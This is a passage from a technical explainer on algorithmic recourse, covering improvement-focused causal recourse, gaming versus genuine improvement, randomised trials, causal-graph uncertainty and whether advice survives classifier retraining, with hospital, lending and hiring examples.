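where X is 1 for a student who attended office hours, the other three factors are independent standard normal variables, and the pass mark is 1. A student who did not attend scored 0. If nothing else changed, attending would raise the score to exactly 1, a certain pass. If ability stays the same but stress and sleep take new values, the probability of passing is 50 per cent. By the same equation, a student who scored 0 and simply retakes the exam has a 29 per cent chance. Among such students who attend, the pass rate goes from zero to 50 per cent, but well over half of that rise would have happened without the office hours.

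Measuring how much of a person's situation carries over requires paired records. Plečko and colleagues compare a person's rank among similar people before and after, and summarise the link between the two ranks in a number τ, which is 1 if the rank stays the same and 0 if the two ranks are unrelated. An analyst with paired records can estimate τ and test whether the assumed form of the link fits, but without them can only try out several values of τ. In a trial with 500 paired records, simulated based on the HELOC credit data because no real ones were available, the test usually detected a case in which everyone's rank had gone up.

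Compliance and defiance are easier to establish than individual effects, because they are defined only by label frequencies. A lender needs three repayment rates, measured over the same period: the rate among people who moved from X₀ to X, the rate among people who stayed at X₀, and the rate among people who were already at X. It does not need to know what a particular applicant would otherwise have done.

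But the people who act may differ from those who do not. Suppose 30 of a hundred refused applicants would repay, and all 30 follow the advice, along with 30 of the 70 who would default. Half of those who acted then repay. This matches the repayment rate at the new features, so the response meets the definition of compliant even though nobody's label has changed. Plečko and colleagues, like Fokkema and colleagues, exclude this case by assuming that acting depends only on what the analyst observes. The analyst can then correct for the difference by giving more weight to the kinds of people who rarely act. Plečko and colleagues leave the case where acting depends on something unobserved to future work.

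### Offering the advice at random

A lender can deal with that case by choosing at random who gets the advice. Suppose it gives the advice to only one of two groups of 100 refused applicants, each with 30 people who would repay. In the table, 60 people act on the advice and half of them repay, whether or not the advice changed anything.

| | No advice | Advice, nobody's label changes | Advice, people comply |
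|---|---|---|---|
| People who act | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Repay, among those who act | – | 30 | 30 |
| Repay, among those who do not act | 30 | 0 | 12 |
| Repay in total | 30 | 30 | 42 |

In the right-hand column, the 60 are a typical selection of the refused applicants, so 18 of them would have repaid without the advice. The total number who repay distinguishes the two explanations. If it stays at 30, the advice only sorted people. If it rises to 42, the advice produced 12 additional good borrowers among the 60 who acted, an average gain of 20 percentage points, which is the full difference between 30 and 50 per cent. Because the same amount of time passes for both groups, the comparison also removes the part of the improvement that would have happened anyway, as with the students who simply retook the exam.

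The calculation assumes that the advice affects only people who act on it and that the other group does not hear about it. The second assumption may fail because people share advice, as the simulated people did in the work by Chen and colleagues. The groups must also be larger than those in the table. A difference of 12 between groups of a hundred could easily be due to chance, but a difference of 120 between groups of a thousand could not.

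A hospital could run such a trial fairly easily, because it could test everyone in both groups at their next visit. A lender would have to lend to everyone in both groups, or to a random sample of them, including those who received no advice and those who ignored it. Most of these people would default, which would harm them as well as the lender. Smaller loans would limit the harm, but someone who repays a small loan might have defaulted on a large one.

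## Can the advice be limited to actions that change the true label?

A lender can use a randomised trial to learn whether its advice makes people more likely to repay, but only after they have followed it. Improvement-focused causal recourse, which König and colleagues proposed in 2022, aims to predict this beforehand. It uses a causal model to estimate how each possible action would affect the true label, then picks the easiest action that is likely enough to make the label favourable, without considering the classifier's decision.

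### The improvement probability

Let x be a rejected person's features and a an action open to them. The *improvement probability* is

γ(a) = P(Y_after = 1 | x, do(a)),

the probability that the true label is favourable once the person has acted. Improvement-focused causal recourse is the action that solves

minimise cost(a) over feasible actions a such that γ(a) is at least the target,

where the target is a chosen probability such as 0.9. The only difference from causal recourse is that the condition concerns the true label and not the classifier's output.

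This difference rules out recommending cough drops. Acting on an effect variable, or on a feature that is merely correlated with the label, does not change the label. As long as every change has a cost, dropping such a change lowers the total cost and leaves γ the same, so the lowest-cost action that meets the target never includes one. The method therefore recommends changes to cause variables only.

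König and colleagues give two ways to calculate γ. The individual version uses the full structural causal model, including its equations and noise distributions. The person's true label is unknown, so the calculation considers both possible labels and weights each by its probability. For each label, it infers the noise terms from the person's features, carries out the action in the model and computes the new label. The weighted average of the results is γ.

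For the unvaccinated visitor with symptoms in the hospital example, this is the earlier calculation with fixed noise terms, so γ is 99.5 per cent for vaccination and 0.5 per cent for cough drops.

Analysts seldom know all the equations, but the subgroup version needs only ordinary data and the causal graph (a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the ones it directly influences). It also assumes that no unobserved factor influences two of the variables. The calculation averages over people who match the applicant on every feature that the action cannot affect. In the hospital example, vaccination affects both infection and symptoms, so there is nothing to match on and γ is the figure for the whole population, 91 per cent. If the hospital also recorded postcodes, it could calculate γ separately for people with the visitor's postcode.

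It is right to ignore the visitor's cough, because data on vaccinated people record who has a cough after vaccination, and these are not the same people who had one before it. Only 34.7 per cent of vaccinated people with symptoms are free of Covid, so matching on the cough would make the vaccine look far less useful to this visitor than it is. Plečko and colleagues construct a case in which the same mistake reduces a 50 per cent chance of acceptance to zero.

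Finding the action that takes the least effort requires a lot of computation, because the search has to choose both which causes to change and what values to give them. Ten causes have 1,024 possible subsets, even before any values are chosen. König and colleagues use a genetic algorithm, which keeps a pool of candidate actions and repeatedly recombines the better ones.

### Will the classifier accept people who improve?

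The search could require acceptance as well as improvement, but König and colleagues decide against this. The extra condition would be redundant if improvement always led to acceptance. Otherwise, it would keep people from an easier way to improve only because the classifier would still reject them. They instead examine how often a good classifier will accept people who have followed the advice.

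Suppose the classifier accepts people whose score is above a threshold t, and that the average score after the action equals γ. Let η be the probability of acceptance. Accepted people have scores of at most 1, and refused people have scores of at most t. The average score can therefore be no higher than it would be if everyone had the maximum for their group:

γ ≤ η × 1 + (1 − η) × t.

Solving for η gives

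η ≥ (γ − t)/(1 − t).

With γ = 0.95 and t = 0.5, this is 0.45/0.5 = 0.9. In the worst case, 90 of 100 people score 1 and the other 10 score exactly 0.5, which is just too low. The average is then the required 0.95.

| Improvement probability γ | Acceptance at least, t = 0.5 | Acceptance at least, t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 0.90 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

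The guarantee is weak when γ is close to the threshold. For example, a bank that accepts only applicants with at least a 75 per cent chance of repaying can promise nothing to those who reach exactly 75 per cent on average. König and colleagues mention that a threshold of zero would make acceptance certain, but a bank with that threshold would accept everyone and have little need for a classifier.

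The derivation assumes that the average score equals γ. In the subgroup version, this assumption holds for an ordinary Bayes-optimal classifier if there are no hidden common causes and people end up with feature combinations that already occur in the data. Under these conditions, acting on causes does not change the relation between features and label, so the scores remain accurate on average.

It can fail in the individual version, because the causal calculation uses the person's old features, whereas an ordinary classifier receives only the new ones. In the earlier example of the chain X₁ → Y → X₂, the person who moved from (0, 2) to (1, 2) is certain to have the favourable label, Y = 2, but only two thirds of the people who were at (1, 2) all along have it. An ordinary classifier with a threshold of 0.75 would therefore refuse the person who moved.

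König and colleagues' solution is a second classifier for people who return after acting. Its score is

P(Y_after = 1 | new features, old features, do(a)),

and its average equals γ by the law of total probability. To use it, an institution has to keep the old file and know what the person did in between. It also has to accept that two people with identical current features may get different decisions. In the chain example with a threshold of 0.75, the person who moved to (1, 2) gets in, while someone who was there from the start does not. That may be accurate, but it would be hard to explain to the second person.

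### The simulations

The 2022 paper tests the method on four simulated models, with ten runs of 200 people each. One has three features that all cause the label, and another has two causes and one effect. In the hiring model, experience and a degree influence whether a programmer has senior-level skill, and the classifier also uses three GitHub figures (commits, programming languages and stars). The Covid model has seven features, including vaccination, population density, fever and fatigue, and is inspired by a real screening tool that hospitals could use to decide which visitors to test.

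König and colleagues compared their method with counterfactual explanations and causal recourse. They set targets of 0.75, 0.85, 0.9 and 0.95 for the probability of improvement in their own method and the probability of acceptance in causal recourse. The table gives the range of average results over all targets and versions. "Refits" are other classifiers with similar accuracy, trained on the same original data.

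| Model | Advice aims at | Favourable true label afterwards | Accepted by original classifier | Accepted by refits | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three causes | acceptance | 41–49% | 86–100% | 60–72% | 2.4–3.1 |
| Three causes | improvement | 75–95% | 93–100% | 90–99% | 3.3–4.2 |
| Two causes, one effect | acceptance | 17–25% | 91–100% | 63–73% | 2.2–2.4 |
| Two causes, one effect | improvement | 69–96% | 77–100% | 76–100% | 2.1–3.3 |
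| Hiring | acceptance | 0% | 100% | 66–86% | 0.1–4.1 |
| Hiring | improvement | 93–98% | 93–98% | 93–98% | 4.7–11.2 |
| Covid | acceptance | 0–1% | 92–100% | 91–100% | 0.5–0.8 |
| Covid | improvement | 61–95% | 61–95% | 61–95% | 1.1–2.0 |

In the hiring model, advice aimed at acceptance got every applicant past the original classifier but made none of them a skilled programmer. Advice aimed at improvement told them to get a degree or gain experience, and nearly all of them became qualified. The Covid model shows a similar but less complete contrast.

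In the model with three causes, every feature influences the label, so gaming is impossible. Yet fewer than half of the people who followed acceptance-focused advice ended up with a favourable label, because they stopped at the decision boundary, where a favourable label is as likely as an unfavourable one. Restricting advice to causes therefore does not make success likely by itself. The target also has to be well above one half. In this model, a target of 0.95 brought the share with a favourable label to 94 or 95 per cent.

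Errors in the fitted classifier may explain why the acceptance-focused figures were slightly below 50 per cent. A search for the easiest way across the boundary tends to find places where the classifier is too lenient. The refitted classifiers accepted only 60 to 72 per cent of these people, which supports this explanation. However, part of that gap may arise because the original classifiers in the three-variable models used a penalty that shrinks the weights, and the refits did not.

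The Covid figures from König and colleagues do not fit their conclusion that other classifiers are unlikely to accept people who follow acceptance-focused advice. The refitted classifiers accepted 91 to 100 per cent of the people who had only changed their symptoms, and 61 to 95 per cent of those who had tried to lower their risk. All of these classifiers were trained on data in which symptoms predict infection, so changing symptoms could produce a wrong prediction from any of them. A visitor who cared only about getting in would have done better to hide the symptoms, which took about half the effort or less. Retraining on people who have already acted is a separate case, discussed in the next section.

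The low end of the Covid results comes from the subgroup version, which achieved 61, 73, 81 and 90 per cent against targets of 75, 85, 90 and 95 per cent. The individual version came much closer, with 81, 85, 89 and 95 per cent. König and colleagues explain that the subgroup may include people whom the classifier had accepted from the start, while only rejected people receive the advice, and rejected people are more likely to have unobserved factors working against them. The paper suggests telling a visitor that, among people with the same postcode, vaccination leads to acceptance with at least a certain probability. That can be true of the postcode as a whole but too optimistic for a rejected visitor.

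In all four models, König and colleagues calculated the advice using causal knowledge taken from the model that generated the data. The results are therefore good evidence that the method works as intended when the causal model is right, but not evidence about what happens when it is wrong.

### A heavier burden on applicants

Improvement-focused advice takes more effort to follow. In the hiring model, causal recourse usually cost between 0.1 and 0.3, while improvement-focused advice cost about 10 with a target of at least 0.85. With a target of 0.75, its average cost was just under 5 but varied greatly from run to run. These numbers depend on the costs that König and colleagues assigned to each action. One unit of experience, or one step up in education, costs the same as 50,000 commits. In the Covid model, by contrast, an additional vaccine dose costs the same as a one-unit change in a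 symptom, which overstates the effort of hiding a symptom with something like cough drops.

Improvement can take less effort than following a counterfactual explanation, which sometimes requires unnecessary work because it does not account for side effects. In the model with two causes and one effect, the individual version with a target of 0.75 had an average cost of 2.16, slightly below the 2.28 for a counterfactual explanation. Of the people who followed the individual version, 77 per cent had a favourable label afterwards, compared with 17 per cent of those who followed a counterfactual explanation.

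Some people get no useful advice. In the simple hospital example, 1,310 of the 10,000 rejected visitors are already vaccinated. Vaccination is the only cause in that model, so with a target of 0.9 there is nothing to recommend to them, even though 455 of them are free of Covid. Those 455 need a test or some other way to challenge the decision, rather than a way to improve.

Wrongly rejected job applicants are worse off, because the method does recommend a change to them. A good programmer without a degree may look like the many unskilled applicants whom the classifier rejects, and the advice will be to get a degree. That could take years and a great deal of money, for a skill the person already has. Tidying up their GitHub profile would have corrected the mistake in an afternoon. An employer could prevent this by offering a programming test before giving any advice.

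A cause can also be something no institution should ask people to change. Population density is a cause of infection in the seven-variable model, so moving to a less crowded district counts as an improvement. An institution can exclude such actions from the optimisation or penalise them heavily, but someone has to decide which ones, because the causal model doesn't identify them.

### Labels that are hard to define

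König and colleagues list vague labels among the open problems for their method. Whether a programmer is "qualified", for example, is less clearly defined than whether a loan applicant repays within two years. In the simulation, skill is a variable with its own equation. A real employer has no such variable and must use something it has recorded, such as managers' ratings or earlier recruiters' decisions.

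What counts as an improvement depends on which record is used as the label. König and colleagues note that certain keywords in a CV may correlate with qualification, although adding them does not make anyone more able. If the label is ability, the keywords are at best an effect of it, and the method will never recommend adding them. If the employer instead uses past interview invitations as the label, because that is what its files contain, the keywords may be a cause of the label, since recruiters may have invited people partly because of them. In that case, adding keywords would be the easiest "improvement", and the method would recommend it with a high and quite accurate γ.

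The running example in König and colleagues' 2025 paper comes close to this difficulty. A company's classifier learns from records of who was invited to an interview, while the target in the paper's causal graph is the applicant's qualification. Invitations match qualification only if the earlier recruiters judged well. If they favoured graduates of certain universities regardless of skill, a degree from one of those universities would improve the recorded label without making the applicant better at programming.

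More data cannot solve this problem, because it would contain the same label. An employer would have to measure something closer to what it wants, for instance by having applicants complete a piece of work and grading it without seeing their names.

### When the causal model is wrong

The most basic mistake is to reverse an arrow in the causal graph. In Miller and colleagues' example, a software company cannot tell from its records whether contributing to open-source projects builds skill or skilled people like to contribute. Suppose 80 per cent of contributors and 30 per cent of non-contributors are skilled. If contributing builds skill and there are no hidden common causes, a non-contributor who starts contributing has an improvement probability of 80 per cent. If skill leads people to contribute instead, the probability is 30 per cent, the same as for doing nothing. An analyst who wrongly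 assumes that contributing builds skill would recommend gaming and describe it as improvement.

A hidden common cause can lead to a similar error even when the arrow is correct. In the earlier loan example, most of the gap in repayment between people with smaller and larger balances came from careful habits, not the money. A lender who assumed there were no hidden common causes would promise an applicant with a $5,000 bonus a 50 per cent chance of repaying, when the real figure is 38 per cent. The acceptance guarantee would also fail, because the classifier's scores would be too high for people who had acted. König and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is hard to test.

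The individual version can go wrong even if every causal arrow is right and there are no hidden common causes, because it also depends on the form of the equations. In the hospital model, a noise term of 1 makes the label the opposite of the vaccination status. A vaccinated visitor with symptoms has a 65.3 per cent probability of being infected, and according to the equation this infection would not have occurred without the vaccine. The improvement probability is therefore 65.3 per cent for undoing the vaccination and 34.7 per cent for doing nothing. With a target of 60 per cent, the method would recommend undoing the vaccination.

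The figure is 3.4 per cent instead of 65.3 under the alternative model described earlier, which fits the same data but in which the vaccine never causes an infection. The subgroup version gives 9 per cent under both models, since it uses only the graph. It is less precise when the equations are right, but it relies on fewer assumptions that could be wrong. It therefore seems the better choice for most institutions, even though its estimates may be too optimistic for rejected people.

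### Advice that works under several graphs

When the causal graph is uncertain, one option is to look for an action that succeeds under every graph consistent with the data. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (Li, Sinnott and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a mortgage applicant whose data fit both a graph in which savings reduce debt and one in which debt prevents saving. The easiest action under each graph fails under the other. Changing both savings and debt is slightly harder but works under either graph.

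Their method lists all the graphs that imply the same statistical independences between variables, and fits a set of equations to each one. It then searches for the action that takes the least effort while still leading to acceptance, with a safety margin, under every graph. A looser version requires success under only a chosen share of the graphs, such as 80 per cent.

Sometimes no action can pass the strict test. Li and colleagues prove this for the case where a person can change only one feature, the classifier depends on another, and the data don't show which of the two influences the other. If the classifier's feature influences the one the person can change, changing the latter has no effect on the decision. The same reasoning applies to the true label. If an applicant can change only their open-source contributions, and we don't know whether contributing improves skill or skill leads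 to contributing, no action is sure to improve their skill.

The looser version offers advice to more people, but the advice can be much worse. In a simulation with a chain of 20 variables, the data were compatible with 20 graphs, and 1,000 rejected people sought advice.

| Requirement | People who received advice | Advice that really worked | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success under all 20 graphs | 341 | 251 | 74% |
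| Success under 80 per cent of the graphs | 436 | 184 | 42% |

The looser requirement allows an action to fail under four of the 20 graphs, and one of those may be the true graph. All 436 recommendations had passed a fresh check against the fitted models, but more than half still failed. The strict version also fell short of 100 per cent, because Li and colleagues had estimated the equations from only 128 observations.

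How much an uncertain graph matters depends on what people can change. In a simulated loan model with four possible graphs, the strict version found advice for 94 per cent of applicants if they could add to their savings directly, and for 20 per cent if they could not. When Li and colleagues also treated the direction between income and savings as unknown, the figure for applicants who could not add to their savings directly fell to 2 per cent. Requiring the advice to succeed under only half of the graphs raised it back to about 20 per cent.

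The main limitation for improvement is that Li and colleagues define success as acceptance, so an action that succeeds under every graph may still be gaming. Cough drops would pass their test, because suppressing a symptom gets a visitor admitted whichever graph is correct. One could add the true label to the graphs and require improvement under each, but Li and colleagues do not test this. They also assume that there are no hidden common causes.

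### Advice with less causal knowledge

Other recent work requires less than a complete causal graph. Naggita's doctoral thesis, *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026), sorts features into those people can use to improve and those they can only game. An employer can probably place a degree in the first group and the number of commits in the second with some confidence, even if it could not draw all the arrows between them.

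König and colleagues' 2022 paper shows that if causal recourse may act only on causes, and guarantees a certain average score in the subgroup, then the probability of improvement is at least as high as that score. An institution with a list of causes could therefore keep its existing recourse software, block all the gameable features and demand a score of 0.9 instead of 0.5. But this again depends on conditions that the list cannot ensure: there are no hidden common causes, the classifier's scores are accurate, and the software correctly predicts how a change in one feature affects the others.

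Avasarala and colleagues (2026), who design the classifier and the advice together, assume that the causal graph and the strength of each effect in it are known. König and colleagues (2025) leave incomplete causal knowledge and hidden common causes to future work.

A different approach is to learn from what happens to people who follow the advice. Kanamori, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Recourse for Long-Term Improvement*, note that existing methods cannot ensure improvement unless the true relation between features and outcomes is known. They treat assigning actions to people as an online learning task, in which the system makes recommendations one after another and adjusts them as it learns. One of their two solutions is a contextual bandit, which chooses an action based on a person's features, observes the result of that action only, and uses it to choose better for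 the next person. The other uses Bayesian optimisation, which estimates how well each option would work and how uncertain that estimate is, then uses both to pick the next option to try. In their experiments, both solutions found improving actions for more people than existing methods did.

Learning in this way replaces some of the causal assumptions with experience, but the first people advised get recommendations based on very little evidence, and some will spend money or time on actions that turn out to be useless. The approach also depends on seeing true labels reasonably soon. A hospital that tests its visitors could correct bad advice within days, but a lender that waits two years to learn who has defaulted would keep giving the same bad advice to everyone who applied in the meantime.

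## Does the advice still work after the classifier is retrained?

An institution that regularly retrains its classifier will eventually train it on people who followed its advice. König and colleagues test this in their 2022 paper with the hospital example, where the classifier admits everyone without symptoms and the easiest action to recommend is suppressing them. They combine 2,000 records from before the advice with 2,000 from after it and refit the logistic regression. The weight on being free of symptoms falls from 5.1 to 3.3, the weight on vaccination rises from 3.7 to 4.1, and the constant changes from −4.3 to −4.8. An unvaccinated visitor without symptoms now scores σ(−4.8 + 3.3) = 0.18, so the hospital turns unvaccinated people away whether or not they have symptoms.

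### What the new records contain

The label frequencies behind the new weights can be calculated from the model's equations. The calculation uses 20,000 visitors before the advice and the same 20,000 afterwards, once all 10,000 rejected people have taken cough drops.

| Visitors | Free of Covid, before only | Free of Covid, before and after combined | Old score | New score | New decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
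| Unvaccinated, symptoms | 45 of 8,690 (0.5%) | 45 of 8,690 (0.5%) | 0.01 | 0.01 | reject |
| Unvaccinated, no symptoms | 855 of 1,310 (65.3%) | 1,755 of 11,310 (15.5%) | 0.69 | 0.18 | reject |
| Vaccinated, symptoms | 455 of 1,310 (34.7%) | 455 of 1,310 (34.7%) | 0.35 | 0.33 | reject |
| Vaccinated, no symptoms | 8,645 of 8,690 (99.5%) | 17,745 of 18,690 (94.9%) | 0.99 | 0.93 | admit |

Before the advice, 95 per cent of healthy visitors and 5 per cent of infected ones had no symptoms, so an absence of symptoms multiplied the odds that a visitor was healthy by 19. In the combined records, the figures are 97.5 and 52.5 per cent, and the factor is less than two. Among unvaccinated people, there are 9 healthy visitors for every 91 infected ones. Multiplying those odds by 19 gives 171 to 91, which favours admission, but even doubling them gives only 18 to 91, which does not favour admission.

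Of the 10,000 people who took cough drops, the retrained classifier admits only the 1,310 who were already vaccinated. It also rejects the 1,310 unvaccinated visitors who never had symptoms or needed advice, although 855 of them are healthy. This happens even if the hospital has few new records, because the probability that an unvaccinated person without symptoms is healthy drops below one half once about 5 per cent of the data comes from after the advice.

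Retraining helps the hospital. If everyone keeps hiding their symptoms, the new classifier misclassifies 9 per cent of visitors, compared with 50 per cent for the old one. But the old one misclassified only 5 per cent before the advice, when symptoms were still informative.

Had the hospital recommended vaccination, retraining would have changed nothing, because with fixed noise terms that response is compliant.

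### Performative validity

König and colleagues (2025) define *performative validity* for a recourse method. Suppose the original classifier is Bayes-optimal, or accepts at some other fixed threshold t, and the institution replaces it with the optimal classifier for a mixture of old and new data. The method is performatively valid for a group of people if the new classifier accepts every feature profile in the group that the old one accepted, whatever share of the data comes from people who have acted.

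The label probability at a profile x in the mixed data is

h_mixed(x) = w × h(x) + (1 − w) × h_new(x),

where h(x) is the probability for people who had the profile all along, h_new(x) is the probability for people who reached it by following the advice, and w is the first group's share of the people now at x. König and colleagues prove that the old and new classifiers agree on the label probability of every accepted profile exactly when, given a person's new features, it does not help to know whether the person acted. A compliant response meets this condition by definition.

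Advice that takes people only as far as the decision boundary has no margin for error. At the boundary h(x) equals t, so if the newcomers do even slightly worse than the people already there, the combined success rate falls below t and the retrained classifier rejects both groups. The loan applicant who banked a bonus became a better borrower, but has a 38 per cent chance of repaying, compared with 50 per cent for the people who already had that salary and balance. Once a few such applicants are in the data, an optimal lender with a threshold of one half refuses everyone with that salary and balance.

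Performative validity is a weaker requirement than stability, a standard notion in research on predictions that change what they predict. A classifier is *performatively stable* if it is still optimal for the population that results from using it. A recourse method can be performatively valid even if the optimal classifier changes, as long as no one loses their acceptance because of the change.

### Two ways for advice to fail

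In the bonus example the hidden cause was careful habits, which affected both the balance and repayment. Even without such hidden common causes, advice can invalidate itself, and König and colleagues prove that there are then only two possible sources of failure:

- The advice changes an effect variable, as cough drops do.
- An effect variable influences the advice, either because the classifier uses it to decide whom to reject or because the recourse method uses it to decide what to recommend.

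If neither applies, the advice is performatively valid. If one does, it may still be valid, depending on the equations.

The first kind of advice fails because an effect stops predicting the label when many people change it without changing its cause. Because of the second source of failure, even advice that really makes people better qualified can stop working.

### A degree that loses its value

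The example in the 2025 paper is about hiring. Applicants' levels of autonomy are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the employer cannot see them. Applicants without a degree are qualified if their autonomy is above 0.55, and a degree lowers this requirement to 0.45. Among applicants without a degree, only the qualified are active on GitHub, while everyone with a degree is active. With 2,000 applicants, half of whom have a degree, the employer sees three profiles.

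| Profile | Applicants | Qualified | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No degree, no GitHub activity | 550 | 0 | reject |
| No degree, GitHub activity | 450 | 450 | accept |
| Degree, GitHub activity | 1,000 | 550 | accept |

The employer advises the 550 rejected applicants to take a degree, which is a cause of qualification. The advice works for the 100 whose autonomy lies between 0.45 and 0.55. The other 450 remain unqualified, so 18.2 per cent of the new graduates are qualified, compared with 55 per cent of the old ones. If new graduates make up a fifth of the people with this profile, the qualified share is 0.2 × 18.2 + 0.8 × 55 = 47.6 per cent. (König and colleagues print 48.4, but their formula gives 47.6.) Because this is below one half, the retrained classifier rejects everyone with a degree, including the 100 who became qualified by taking one and the 550 who were qualified before.

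The degree has the same effect on everybody, but the employer gave the advice only to people without GitHub activity, who all have low autonomy. Once they have a degree, they are active on GitHub like every other graduate, so their files no longer show the lack of activity that set them apart.

The employer could avoid this by ignoring GitHub activity, but a classifier that used only the degree would be wrong about 45 per cent of the original applicants instead of 22.5 per cent. It would reject all 1,000 people without a degree. If they all took one, 55 per cent would be qualified, the same as among existing graduates, so the advice would be valid.

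König and colleagues call the result concerning because it shows that even advice to act on causes has no general guarantee. But the advice in this example is poor. For a rejected applicant, the degree has an improvement probability of 18 per cent, so the individual version of improvement-focused causal recourse would not recommend it at a target of, say, 0.9. A high target also offers some protection against retraining. If the action is certain to lead to a particular profile, and the newcomers there are qualified at least as often as the threshold requires, then mixing them with people whom the classifier already accepted cannot bring the profile's qualification rate below the threshold. This protection is weaker when the action could lead to several profiles, because the target then applies to the average, and newcomers at one of the profiles may be qualified much less often.

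### When advice on causes stays valid

There are two assumptions under which advice that changes only causes is certain to survive retraining, whether or not the classifier uses effect variables.

The first is fresh noise, which means that the unobserved causes are redrawn, as in the hospital example when the label refers to a later visit. What the old features revealed about those causes is then out of date. This assumption doesn't suit the employer example well, because autonomy is a lasting trait. If autonomy were redrawn, 55 per cent of the new graduates would be qualified, and the employer would have no reason to change its mind about degrees.

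Under the second assumption, the unobserved causes stay the same, but a person's features reveal exactly as much about them after the action as before. Take the equations

Y := X_C + U_Y,

X_E := Y + U_E,

where X_C is a cause, X_E is an effect and the true label is favourable if Y is at least 0. Subtracting the cause from the effect gives X_E − X_C = U_Y + U_E. If someone raises X_C by 1, X_E also goes up by 1, and the difference stays the same. The new file therefore contains all the information about the noise that the old one did. In the hiring example it does not, because everybody with a degree has the same GitHub activity.

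König and colleagues show that this second assumption covers linear equations with additive noise and equations that multiply variables and noise together. The hospital model satisfies it too. Its symptom state is the vaccination status plus the two noise terms (mod 2), so vaccination leaves the difference between the two features unchanged. This is why the newly vaccinated visitors matched the others exactly, even though the classifier had rejected them based on their symptoms.

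Neither assumption rescues advice that changes effects. König and colleagues show this with their example of the psychiatric patient who applies to spend a day outside. X_C is now the patient's general score, Y is how safe the patient is that day, and X_E is the result of a quick examination. All three noise terms follow a standard normal distribution, and higher values are safer. The probability that a patient is safe is

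P(Y ≥ 0 | X_C, X_E) = Φ((X_C + X_E)/√2),

so the classifier accepts patients whose two scores add up to at least zero.

A patient with a general score of −1 and an examination result of 0 has a 24 per cent chance of being safe, so the facility refuses them. The easiest advice to follow is to give different answers in the examination and score 1. Half of the patients who had scores of −1 and 1 without such advice are safe. But when a patient has learned which answers to give, the new examination result is no evidence that they are safe. If the noise is drawn again, only the general score helps predict safety, and the probability is Φ(−1), or 16 per cent. If the noise stays the same, the probability is still 24 per cent. In both cases, including patients who followed the advice brings the average probability for this profile below one half, so the retrained classifier refuses the patient.

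With new noise, this happens to everyone who follows the advice and has a general score below zero, about 80 per cent of the patients the facility had refused. The rest stay accepted because their general score is good and their bad examination result probably came from a bad day. With fixed noise, it happens to everyone who follows the advice, because each patient's probability stays below one half.

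### Simulated retraining

König and colleagues tested three kinds of advice in five artificial settings and one based on college grade data, where the task is to predict a student's first-year average. For the college setting, they took a causal graph from earlier work and fitted linear equations to the data. Each setting has one cause and one effect, and the noise stays the same. They made the effect easier to change, so counterfactual explanations and causal recourse recommended changing the effect, while improvement-focused advice recommended changing the cause.

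They trained the original classifiers on 100,000 records. They then computed advice for 5,000 rejected people (1,000 in the college setting), used the equations to simulate these people following it, and retrained the classifiers on data, a third of which came from after the advice. The table gives the change in the acceptance rate among people who had followed the advice, in percentage points, averaged over ten runs. Where causal recourse has two figures, they are for the individual and subgroup versions.

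| Setting | Counterfactual explanations | Causal recourse | Improvement-focused advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, added noise | −94 | −93, −90 | 0 |
| Linear, multiplied noise | −85 | −85 | 0 |
| Nonlinear, added noise | −88 | −87 | 0 |
| Nonlinear, multiplied noise | −1 | −16, −1 | 0 |
| Cubic | −98 | −98 | 0 |
| College grades | −81 | −81, −79 | 0 |

In the nonlinear setting with multiplicative noise, people who changed an effect variable had a label probability 12 to 16 percentage points lower on average than the original data implied. This seldom put them below the threshold, so most kept their acceptance. In the other settings, nearly everyone who changed an effect variable lost their acceptance.

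For improvement-focused advice, the theorem already covers the two linear settings and the college setting, so the zeros there are expected. The other three settings are more informative because they violate the second assumption. In the cubic setting, the relation between features and label changed in people's favour. Those who followed the individual version of the advice had a favourable label 21 percentage points more often than would be expected from their new features.

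The gap between the methods is probably near its largest here, because effect variables took less effort to change than causes, so the two acceptance-focused methods always recommended changing effects. Where changing a cause takes less effort, they might recommend the same thing as the improvement-focused method. Also, nobody in the college data received advice or applied again. The drop of about 80 points is a prediction that assumes the fitted equations are correct and everyone follows the advice.

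### When places are limited

Advice can also stop working without any retraining. Suppose a university accepts the 100 highest-scoring of 1,000 applicants and tells the rest the lowest accepted score. If 200 of those rejected raise their scores to exactly that level and everyone applies again, 99 of the original 100 still rank above them, and the 200 are tied with the other one for the last place.

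*Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition* (Jabbari, 2026) studies this problem assuming that the relation between features and qualification stays the same. Everyone follows the advice and the classifier's scores stay as accurate as before, but the advice fails because acceptance depends on other people's scores as well as one's own. Someone who gets in by aiming for a higher score takes a place from someone else.

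Jabbari proposes that the institution should jointly decide which rejected people to advise and what score each should aim for, accounting for how much their efforts will raise the threshold. In experiments on four real and two artificial datasets, personal targets could get a larger share of the rejected people accepted than a single target for all, but they required more effort. A single target often gave a better trade-off between acceptances and effort when the aim was to get a smaller share accepted. Under both approaches, the institution advises some applicants not to try, which spares them wasted effort but may be difficult to justify to them.

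### Retraining again and again

A lender that retrains once will probably do so again. In *Endogenous Macrodynamics in Algorithmic Recourse*, Altmeyer, Angela and colleagues (2023) simulated repeated rounds of advice and retraining with several recourse methods. In their opening example, people who follow the advice join the favourable class in the data. Each retraining moves the decision boundary towards the people still rejected, so the next round of advice is easier to follow. Altmeyer and colleagues imagine a bank that lends to more and more people who are less and less creditworthy.

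The boundary moves in the opposite direction from the hospital's because the two are retrained on different labels. The hospital retrains on who was infected. A bank that labeled every approved applicant as good, without waiting to see who repaid, would keep relaxing its standards, and its advice would continue to work until borrowers began to default. Altmeyer and colleagues also describe a university that stops offering recourse after noticing that more of its students are failing, which hurts future applicants who had no part in it.

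Avasarala and colleagues analyse repeated retraining mathematically. In their model the true label is a number y, such as a measure of creditworthiness, and the institution predicts it with a weighted sum of the features, wᵀx. There is no threshold, and everyone receives advice. The recommended action a is the one that maximises the new score minus the cost of acting,

wᵀ(x + G_xᵀa) − aᵀCa/κ.

The matrix C contains the costs, and κ says how easily people can change. G_x describes how a change in one feature spreads to the others, and a similar matrix G_y describes its effect on the true label. With A for the matrix of direct effects between features, G_x is I + A + A² + …, where each further term adds the effects that pass through one more feature. The solution is

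a* = (κ/2) C⁻¹ G_x w.

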